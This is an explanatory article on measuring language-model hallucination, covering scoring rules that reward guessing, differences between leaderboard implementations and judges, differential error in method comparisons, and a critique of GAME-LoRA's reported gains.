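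Training may not lower the probabilities of all the listed answers by the same proportion. If the true answer fell to 1% and the false one to 6%, MC2 would drop to 0.14, and the paper would report more hallucination from a model that had stopped asserting the falsehood. Scores could also improve on the TruthfulQA questions whose true answers include a refusal, because training would make the refusal's wording more likely.

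Abstaining can make a model look even worse when the labels are yes/no. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 texts correctly and 40 wrongly. After training, it answers "not sure" on 40 texts where it had been guessing and was right half the time. That leaves 40 correct labels, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. If the scorer accepts only "Yes" or "No" and counts everything else as an error, one minus accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, although the model makes half as many false judgements. If the software instead compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", it assigns a label to every text, so the score doesn't reflect abstentions. Adding "not sure" as a permitted label wouldn't help unless the scoring rule also changed, because plain accuracy would still count it as incorrect.

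These examples show that the effect is possible, not how large it is in practice. A direct test would train a model to decline and score it on both forms before and after. Two of the models Bang and colleagues tested at least show that a model can be more accurate and still hallucinate more:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% |
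| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 50.2% |

The newer model attempted many more questions and gave more right answers, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. A team that reported only one minus accuracy would conclude that hallucination had fallen by about 10 percentage points. The two models may differ in more than their willingness to answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention.

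### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps hallucinations persist. The *Nature* article *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* followed, and Georgia Tech announced it under the same title.

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q. Declining always scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Developers want their models to do well on such tests, so Kalai and colleagues expect training to favour models that guess.

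"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to score answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

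| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and ended up with 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

Combining accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions only partly removes the incentive to guess. Wei and colleagues suggest an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number attempted. A guess with probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score when q is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from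 any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues mention this kind of loophole and offer a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

Kalai and colleagues want to put the penalty in the prompt. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then:

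q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the preprint has 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 90% gives 9. With a 50% threshold, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results would score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's would score −51, although both models might have answered differently if they had known about the penalty.

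The same calculation can inform the choice between the two Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B's additional attempts produced about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point, those attempts raise the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.44 points. Accuracy implicitly sets that penalty at zero.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks have to change, because building a few better hallucination tests would have little effect while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing. For the same reason, they don't think it is enough to add penalties to specialist hallucination tests, as researchers have done for years.

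Search tools can reduce a model's need to guess by letting it look up answers, but the preprint argues that they won't eliminate the problem, because ordinary accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, and search doesn't prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Who should choose the threshold is a harder question. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error causes, which varies between users and applications, and that any single value is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that stating a threshold still makes the grading objective. If the penalty is left unstated, there is no fixed basis for ranking a cautious model against a bold one, because each is better under some penalties. A stated threshold, t, also lets a researcher vary it and check whether the model declines more often as t rises and whether its remaining answers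 are accurate enough.

They also accept that three categories are crude. A date that is off by one day and an invented biography both count as wrong, and a model can express uncertainty by hedging or leaving out details as well as by declining to answer. They argue that three categories are still better than two.

The argument is weakest where it moves from how benchmarks score answers to how models are trained. The survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much of a model's guessing those rewards cause. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions and scored two points lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so a developer can resist the incentive. It is also unclear whether a model that learns to follow a stated threshold would become more careful with users who don't state one.

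Benchmark designers have only partly addressed the incentive to guess. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy but keeps accuracy as its primary metric for short factual answers. Its secondary metrics are the share of questions a model declines and its accuracy on those it attempts.

### Accuracy and hallucination in current models

The most accurate models in 2026 often don't have the lowest hallucination rates. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest index, at 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

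Fable 5.2's rate follows from its other two scores. An accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 mean that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. A reader who took 57% as the chance of getting a false answer would overestimate it almost fivefold, even on these difficult questions.

Artificial Analysis listed a different leader for each of the three measures on the benchmark's earlier version. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Declining most questions is useful behaviour in a model with little knowledge, but the low rate it can produce is not a sign of knowledge.

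The two measures also give different results for successive versions of the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Accuracy rose by about the same amount, and the two models' index scores are level. The additional wrong answers account for about five points of the nine-point increase in the rate, and the smaller denominator for the other four.

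Accuracy and caution can improve together. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. One minus accuracy would have fallen by only those 4 points, which would not have shown most of the change in behaviour.

Artificial Analysis now counts both measures in its main ranking, which partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. But because the hallucination rate's denominator excludes right answers, an extra right answer can lower the combined score. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined out of 100 gets 10.04 points from the two measures. If it correctly answered one of the declined questions, its accuracy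 would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and its total would fall to 10.00. Dividing wrong answers by all questions would avoid this.

At launch, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its internal test, compared with 51% on AA-Omniscience. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its figure to 2% within hours and later changed it back. The two tests use different questions, so 4.2% and 51% could both be correct. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation gives barely any details of the internal test and omits even the number of items.

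The way an error rate is calculated can change how models rank. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 launch, o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, 7.7 for o3 and 6.8 for GPT-4o, which helps show whether a model lowered its rate by making fewer claims.

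## Why one benchmark name yields different numbers

A published number depends on more than the formula for the rate. Lin and colleagues reported four TruthfulQA scores for the largest GPT-3. People rated 20.4% of its written answers truthful and GPT-judge rated 20.6% truthful, while its MC1 was 21% and its MC2 was 33%. One minus the score is therefore about 80% for the first three and 67% for MC2. All four scores come from one team and one set of questions, and different teams can also differ in their software, prompts, questions and judge.

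### One exam, three implementations

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there on MMLU than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. It doesn't test for hallucination, but the comparison is unusually clear because the models and questions were the same and only the code differed.

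Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations: the code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used. Their prompts differed slightly. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject, for instance, and put "Choices:" before the options. The larger difference was in how each one turned the model's probabilities into an answer:

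- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the model's most probable next token from its whole vocabulary. If that token is "Zygote", the answer is wrong, even if the right letter would have come first among the four.
- The harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the likelihoods of full answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option.

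| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first on the harness but behind both of the larger LLaMA models on the other two. No fixed correction would convert one set of scores into another, because the harness lowered LLaMA-65B by 15 points compared with the original code and raised Falcon-7B by 10. The three weakest models score close to the chance level of 25% when they have to pick a letter, and they probably gained from the harness because it also scored the text of the options.

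Hugging Face gives the example of a team that has trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B. The team would score the model at 48.8% with the harness, compare that with the published 63.7%, and conclude that training had gone badly wrong.

Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. So "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can mean either of two quite different scores unless the paper gives the version. The averaging also confused a user in the forum thread *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), whose average of the harness's subject scores didn't match the overall score in the leaderboard's results. The maintainers replied that they processed the harness's output with their own code and that the displayed score was a plain average over subjects.

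Standard software doesn't make scores comparable if developers report scores from their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. In response, Stanford tested models with simple, uniform prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction, so anyone who gets a different score can look for the cause.

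### TruthfulQA on the same leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard had a TruthfulQA column, but users couldn't tell which score it showed. In *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval?*, paopao0226 asked whether it was MC1, MC2 or a mixture. Another user compared the entries for two LLaMA models with scores from the harness's repository and worked out that it was MC2. The maintainers then added that information to the leaderboard's description.

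In a separate thread, a user named Hamid reported getting different results for Vicuna-13B and asked to see the model's generated answers, which an MC2 evaluation would not have produced.

The leaderboard's surviving data can cause the same confusion. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves results on all 817 questions for 150 leaderboard models, but these are MC1 results, so averaging them won't reproduce the scores the leaderboard displayed. The gap can be as large as the 20 points in Fu and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

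The leaderboard listed TruthfulQA as "0-shot", which normally means that the prompt contains no worked examples. But according to a note by Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, the harness always put six examples before each question, even when the user set the number to zero. These are presumably the six trivia pairs from the original benchmark. A team that wrote its own script and took "0-shot" literally would have used a different prompt. EvalScope also runs TruthfulQA zero-shot by default, but its letter-choice score isn't comparable with the leaderboard's MC2.

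Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard after about a year. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that several of the tests had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on test questions or very similar data. Such training limits comparisons even between scores from identical code, because a later model may have been trained on questions that an earlier one wasn't.

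### Fifteen tasks and two averages

The Hallucinations Leaderboard, from 2024, ran on the same harness but combined many tests. Hong and colleagues sorted 15 tasks into two groups, one for factuality (agreement with world knowledge) and one for faithfulness (agreement with a given text or instruction):

| Group | Tasks | Metric | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (answering from memory) | Exact match | 8 |
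| Factuality | TruthfulQA | MC2 | 6 |
| Factuality | FEVER, True-False (judging claims) | Accuracy | 8 |
| Faithfulness | XSum, CNN/Daily Mail (summarising news) | ROUGE-L | 0 |
| Faithfulness | SQuAD 2.0, NQ-Swap (answering from a passage) | Exact match | 4 |
| Faithfulness | RACE (exam questions on a passage) | Accuracy | 0 |
| Faithfulness | MemoTrap, IFEval (following instructions) | Accuracy | 0 |
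| Faithfulness | FaithDial (labelling dialogue) | Accuracy | 8 |
| Faithfulness | HaluEval (labelling answers) | Accuracy | 0 |

(For FEVER, the paper's main text gives 16 examples instead of 8.)

Each group's score is the simple average of its metrics, although the metrics have very different chance levels. A model that answered no question correctly from memory, guessed on FEVER and True-False, and had an MC2 of 40% would get a factuality score of (0 + 0 + 0 + 40 + 50 + 50)/6, or about 23. GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model on the leaderboard, scored 25, so its score may reflect almost no factual knowledge.

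"The score on the Hallucinations Leaderboard" is also ambiguous because the leaderboard has two scores, one for faithfulness and one for factuality. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 4.6 points higher than its base model on faithfulness but 4.7 points lower on factuality, so a developer could honestly report either a gain or a loss.

The two groups can require opposite answers. NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in a passage with a random name and counts only the replacement as correct. In one example, the passage names Hugh S. Johnson as the voice of Max in *A Goofy Movie*. Llama-2-7B answered "Jason Marsden", the actual voice actor, which counts as wrong.

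The chat version answered "Hugh S", which Hong and colleagues mark as correct but strict exact match with the full name would reject. The answer breaks off just before a full stop, so the software may have been set to end each answer there. Such a setting could lower a model's score even though the model is unchanged.

Hong and colleagues also tested how much the prompt's wording mattered. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write five versions of the instruction for Natural Questions, and they made three TruthfulQA prompts with different separators between the examples and different labels for the question and answer. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across prompts:

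| Model | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27% ± 0.07 | 39% ± 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23% ± 0.2 | 45% ± 1 |

The variation is much smaller than the differences between the two models, so the wording didn't change which one did better on either task. The base model did better on one and the chat model on the other, though both tasks count towards factuality. This is reassuring about small prompt edits, but the team acknowledges that it tried only a narrow set of changes, which didn't include the number of examples or the use of a chat template. Adding examples can matter more, as it did for LLaDA's MC1 in *TRACESTEER*.

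### Replacing the documents and the detector

Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard that tests models on text they write themselves. Each model summarises a set of articles, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below this cut-off.

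In late 2025, the company changed nearly every part of the test. The old version in this table is the one that Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes as of August 2025, and the new one comes from Vectara's announcement:

| | August 2025 | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news | More than 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens long, including law, medicine and finance |
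| Prompt | Asks for a concise summary of the core information | Limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and supplies a sentence for refusing |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | A later commercial version |
| Articles counted | The 831 that every model summarised | Those that the model in question summarised |

DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party summary, identifies the new detector as HHEM-2.3 and warns that the open-source version, HHEM-2.1-Open, may perform differently. A team that runs the open-source version on its own summaries therefore can't assume that its rates match the leaderboard's.

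Most of the models that Vectara singles out had much higher rates on the new version:

| Model | August 2025 | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for the May 2025 update) | Above 10% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's hallucination rate barely changed, and it took first place. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, which had been slightly lower than Gemini's in August, more than quadrupled. These results don't mean that the models got worse. Vectara attributes the increase to the harder articles, and its results partly support this, since rates were higher on complex articles and generally rose with article length. But the prompt and detector also changed. Running the old detector on the new summaries would show how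 much of the increase came from the detector.

The denominator also changed. On the new version, a model can improve its rate by refusing difficult documents, which wasn't possible when every model was scored on the same 831. For this reason, Vectara reports the share of articles each model summarised and limited its top-25 chart to models that summarised at least 95%.

The old rates may not all come from the common set either. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives GPT-4o's rate as 1.49%. With 831 documents, 12 hallucinated summaries would be 1.44% and 13 would be 1.56%, so 1.49% must have a different denominator. The headline is based on the difference between that rate and GPT-5's 1.4%, which is about one summary in 1,000.

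Another leaderboard with ties to Vectara gives different rates again. It uses FaithJudge, a judge model that is given examples of hallucinations people have labelled in other models' responses to the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that FaithJudge agrees with human judgments notably better than existing automated methods do. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4o's rate was 15.9% and o3-mini-high's was 12.5%, compared with 1.5% and 0.8% on Vectara's August list.

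The models' ranking also changed. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest August rate of the 12 models on the poster, at 7.7%, but the third-lowest with FaithJudge, at 9.8%. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses different articles and includes answers to questions as well as summaries, so the judge is only one possible reason for the change in ranking.

### Written answers without GPT-judge

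TruthfulQA's written task has a similar problem, because OpenAI has shut down the models behind GPT-judge. A team can still pay people to apply the original rating rules, but a team that wants automatic scores has to choose another judge. These are some of the replacements, with GPT-judge for comparison:

| Judge | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-judge | 90–96% with people, on models left out of its training |
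| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned by Calvo Figueras and colleagues | Kappa of 0.74 with people in English |
| GPT-4o, combined with two text-overlap scores, in *No One Size Fits All* | ROC-AUC of 0.973 against human labels |
| Qwen3-8B in *TRACESTEER* | None given with the description of its metrics |

The agreement figures are hard to compare because they use different statistics. If half of the answers were truthful, a kappa of 0.74 would correspond to about 87% agreement. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher combined score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't measure how many answers the judge would misgrade at a particular cut-off.

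*No One Size Fits All* also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of other OpenAI models on 1,000 questions and found about 90% agreement, so the score doesn't depend much on which of these judges a team picks. The agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because models from one company may make the same mistakes.

Two judges with similar overall accuracy can give noticeably different scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are truthful and two judges each accept 95% of the truthful ones. A judge that also accepts 5% of the false answers gives a truthfulness score of 50%, while one that accepts 20% of them gives 57.5%. That gap is nearly as large as the eight-point gain that *TRACESTEER* reports for its own method on LLaDA, so a reader could mistake a change of judge for a successful method. The paper's scores for different methods are safer to compare with each other than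 with another paper's, although Qwen3-8B may not have graded everything, since an appendix mentions "GPT-based evaluation".

These papers also use different questions. *TRACESTEER* splits the 817 TruthfulQA questions randomly, once, into 572 for training, 123 for validation and 122 for testing. Each test question therefore counts for 0.8 points, and a different split could give a different baseline.

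*No One Size Fits All* rewords TruthfulQA's questions. It keeps a question only if GPT-4o answers the original correctly but gets one to three of five rewordings wrong, then samples with replacement to reach about 1,050 queries, more than the original benchmark has. GPT-4o's multiple-choice baseline is therefore not a score on TruthfulQA as Lin and colleagues published it. The paper gives this baseline as 81.4% in one place and 80.7% in another, so its method's gain is either 7.4 or 8.1 points.

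### What two numbers must share

Before setting two numbers side by side, a reader should check that they match on each of these details:

| Detail | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | GPT-5's August rate on Vectara's leaderboard was 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort |
| Questions or documents | "TruthfulQA" can mean all 817 questions, a test split of 122 or a reworded selection |
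| Score and any length correction | MC1 and MC2 can differ by 20 points for one model |
| Software and its version | LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on MMLU with the old harness and 63.6% with the original code |
| Prompt, examples and chat template | "Zero-shot" can mean six examples or none |
| Form of the answer | A model may do well on option texts and no better than chance on letters |
| Generation settings | A rule that ends the answer at a full stop can cut off a name |
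| Judge or detector, and its cut-off | A judge that accepts more false answers raises the truthfulness score |
| Refusals and denominator | 20 wrong answers and 30 refusals in 100 questions give a rate of 20% or 29% |
| Averaging | A factuality score and a faithfulness score can move in opposite directions |

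## What a comparison of methods on one proxy can show

A team that runs both methods itself can keep every detail in that table the same for both. How much it can conclude from the comparison then depends on whether the proxy has the same error for each method.

### Which errors cancel

Write P for a method's proxy score, T for the score it would get from the official scorer, and e for the difference between them:

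P = T + e

For a baseline A and a new method B, the measured gain is:

P(B) − P(A) = [T(B) − T(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

Suppose an awkward prompt lowers both methods' scores by 10 points. If the official scores would be 50% and 53%, the proxy gives 40% and 43%, which preserves the 3-point gain. When both methods share code, prompts and items, constant errors like this cancel, even if the team doesn't know their size. But the team can't work out the official scores from the comparison, because getting from 43% to 53% requires knowing the error.

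Error that differs between the methods, called differential error, doesn't cancel. Suppose the prompt lowers A's score by 10 points but B's by only 4, perhaps because B handles unusual formats better. The same proxy scores of 40% and 43% would then correspond to official scores of 50% and 47%, so B would be worse. A proxy gain of 3 points implies an official gain only if the method raises the error (proxy score minus official score) by less than 3 points.

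Results from earlier sections give an idea of how large differential error can be. The table treats the score for written answers as the official one:

| Comparison | Change in proxy | Change in written score | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base to instruction-tuned (Calvo Figueras and colleagues) | MC2: +14.1 | Truthful: +31 | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, six full stops with amplification (Kai and colleagues) | MC1: +3.9 | Truthful and informative: −5.3 | +9.2 |

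MC2 showed the first change in the right direction but at less than half its size. The 31 points are approximate because the human ratings cover only 100 questions. MC1 showed the second change in the wrong direction.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, study the same problem in automatic metrics that choose the better of two systems' outputs. They call it favouritism. In one of their examples, people compare two systems on 300 inputs and find 100 wins for each and 100 draws. A metric that makes 10 errors, all of them turning the second system's wins into wins for the first, puts the first system ahead by 20. Another metric makes 20 errors, but they are equally severe and evenly split between the systems, so it correctly reports a tie. The metric with fewer errors gives the worse comparison.

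Favouritism can also exaggerate a real difference. In machine translation data that von Däniken and colleagues analysed, one system led another by 5.5 percentage points in human preferences, but by 15.3 in preferences computed from the automatic metric COMET-22. A significance test on the COMET-22 preferences would therefore give more confidence in the difference than the human preferences justify.

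### Methods that change the error

A method risks differential error if it changes something other than truthfulness that affects the proxy, such as how often a model answers "Yes" on a yes/no test. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examines contrastive decoding in models that accept images, using POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is in a picture. It attributes the gains on POPE largely to a shift towards "Yes", which happened to balance the answers on some datasets. To check this, the researchers built sham methods that forced a similar shift but could not reduce hallucination. The sham methods improved scores about as much as contrastive decoding.

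*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes a similar control for written captions. The control replaces the method's adjustment to each candidate word with random noise of comparable size. If the noise improved the captions as much as the method did, the content of the adjustment could not explain the gain. A team could apply the same control to a method that changes MC2 by rescaling probabilities.

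For likelihood scores, the risk is greatest when a method learns from the benchmark's own answers. Inference-time intervention does this, and so does TruthX. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, report MC1 for both methods alongside FACTOR, a test in which the model should give the true completion of a passage a higher likelihood than false ones:

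| Model and method | MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.6% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| LLaMA-7B with inference-time intervention | 34.6% | 53.3% | 43.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.6% | 72.2% | 58.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B with TruthX | 50.7% | 63.7% | 62.3% |

FACTOR is also a proxy, so these results don't establish which test is right. But a general improvement in truthfulness should have raised both scores. *TruthFlow* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested written answers on three other datasets and found that inference-time intervention made Llama 3's answers much worse. But on TruthfulQA, the intervention improved both written answers and MC1 scores. Its gains on TruthfulQA appear to be real but partly specific to that benchmark.

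Length and style also affect proxy scores. Fine-tuning on short factual sentences can make the stored answers more likely simply because they have the same form. If a judge model grades written answers, a method that makes them longer or more hedged may change how often the judge is wrong. On yes/no tests, a change in the share of valid labels is enough to change the accuracy.

Differential error is probably smaller when the two versions differ in something minor, such as the learning rate, and produce similar text. Papers on reducing hallucination usually propose methods designed to reshape a model's output, and differential error is harder to rule out for these.

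### GAME-LoRA

*Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026) proposes a training method called GAME-LoRA. Its theory treats a model's attention heads as players in a game. Each head helps to reduce a shared training loss, but that loss doesn't penalize a head for duplicating another head's work or repeating its errors. GAME-LoRA therefore adds two penalties. One reduces correlations between the features that different heads compute, and the other discourages redundancy across the whole set of heads.

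The experiment uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about half a billion parameters. It is trained on 20 million tokens of general text using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The baseline gets the same data and the same number of trainable parameters but no penalties, so a difference between the two models should come from the penalties or from chance.

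The theory defines hallucination as a large gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones. The experiments replace this with six benchmark scores, none of which involves grading a freely written answer for truth. MemoTrap tests whether a model can follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | Baseline | GAME-LoRA | Gain in points | Relative gain in score | Relative fall in one minus score |
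|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 45.8% | 49.1% | 3.3 | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 37.6% | 44.5% | 6.9 | 18.4% | 11.1% |
| HaluEval, summarisation | 43.8% | 50.0% | 6.2 | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| MemoTrap | 64.2% | 65.0% | 0.8 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.2% | 26.3% | 1.1 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.1% | 41.2% | 1.1 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Average | 42.8% | 46.0% | 3.2 | 8.0% | 5.6% |

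The abstract describes the result as "up to 18% hallucination reduction (8% average)". The 18% comes from HaluEval's question-answering task, where guessing between "Yes" and "No" would score 50%. Both models score below that, and none of the six methods in the paper's main comparison scores above 50% on any of the three HaluEval tasks.

The score may have risen only because the model produced more valid labels. If unreadable outputs count as wrong and the model is guessing between two labels, 37.6% corresponds to 75% valid labels and 44.5% to 89%, which would account for the whole gain. The paper doesn't report the share of valid labels, but counting them in the saved outputs would take a few minutes.

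If nearly all the labels were valid, the baseline must have been wrong in a consistent direction, and reversing its labels would have given an accuracy of 62.4%. Reversing GAME-LoRA's labels would have given 55.5%. In that case, GAME-LoRA's labels were less informative about which answers were true, even though its accuracy was higher.

In another of the paper's experiments, one of the penalties was applied at four layers instead of one. The question-answering score was about 57%, which is 28.6% higher than GAME-LoRA's in relative terms. Format alone can't produce a score above chance, so that version had picked up on some difference between true and false answers, either their truth or a cue such as their length. The same version scored about 44% on summarisation, down from 50%, and its MC1 was 7.4% lower in relative terms.

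Results from a larger model give more reason to doubt the HaluEval score. The baseline version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.8% on HaluEval's question answering, almost the same as the 0.5B model's 37.6%. But on Natural Questions, where a model has to write the answer from memory, it scored 18.8% against 6.6%. The larger model knew nearly three times as many answers but was no better at labelling answers on HaluEval, so at this scale the HaluEval score probably reflects something other than knowledge.

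On the written-answer tests, GAME-LoRA barely changed the smaller model's scores, which went from 6.6% to 6.7% on Natural Questions and from 11.1% to 11.2% on PopQA, another test of answering from memory. The paper classes these as knowledge tests and reports the lack of change as a success, because the method did no harm. Hong and colleagues' leaderboard includes both tests in its factuality score.

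The MC2 column of the main comparison probably includes a case of differential error. Two competing methods, ME (41.9%) and ActDec (41.6%), scored higher on MC2 than GAME-LoRA, but neither improved on the baseline's MC1. ME trains the model to spread its probability more evenly, which pulls MC2 towards the share of listed answers that are true. If that share is above 40%, MC2 rises without the model learning anything. Both methods also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

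Under the same test procedure, the model trained with GAME-LoRA matched HaluEval's stored labels more often than the model trained without it. This result doesn't establish that the GAME-LoRA model writes fewer false statements.

### Points and percentages

The 18% is a relative gain in accuracy, 6.9 points divided by the starting score of 37.6%. A "hallucination reduction" would more naturally mean a fall in the error rate. Taken as one minus the score, that rate fell from 62.4% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 11%. Calculated this way, the average over the six benchmarks is 5.6% instead of 8.0%.

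Dividing a gain by the starting score makes it look larger on tests where the model started out badly. A model that went from 1% to 2% correct would get a "hallucination reduction" of 100% and still be wrong 98% of the time. One that went from 90% to 95% would get 5.6%, although it had halved its errors.

Expressing a gain as a percentage of a score also brings back the constant error that subtraction removed. In the first invented example, the gain was 3 points on both scales, but that was 7.5% of the proxy score of 40% and 6% of the official score of 50%. A team that wants the error to cancel should therefore report each method's score and the difference in points. If it adds a percentage, it should state which score is the denominator.

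### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that it could have contained, so a difference between two scores may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for estimating how much. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The GAME-LoRA paper's appendix gives 1,024 samples per task. At that sample size, the standard errors on HaluEval's question answering task are 1.5 points for the baseline and 1.6 for GAME-LoRA. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.5² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the 6.9-point gain would then run from 2.6 to 11.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled.

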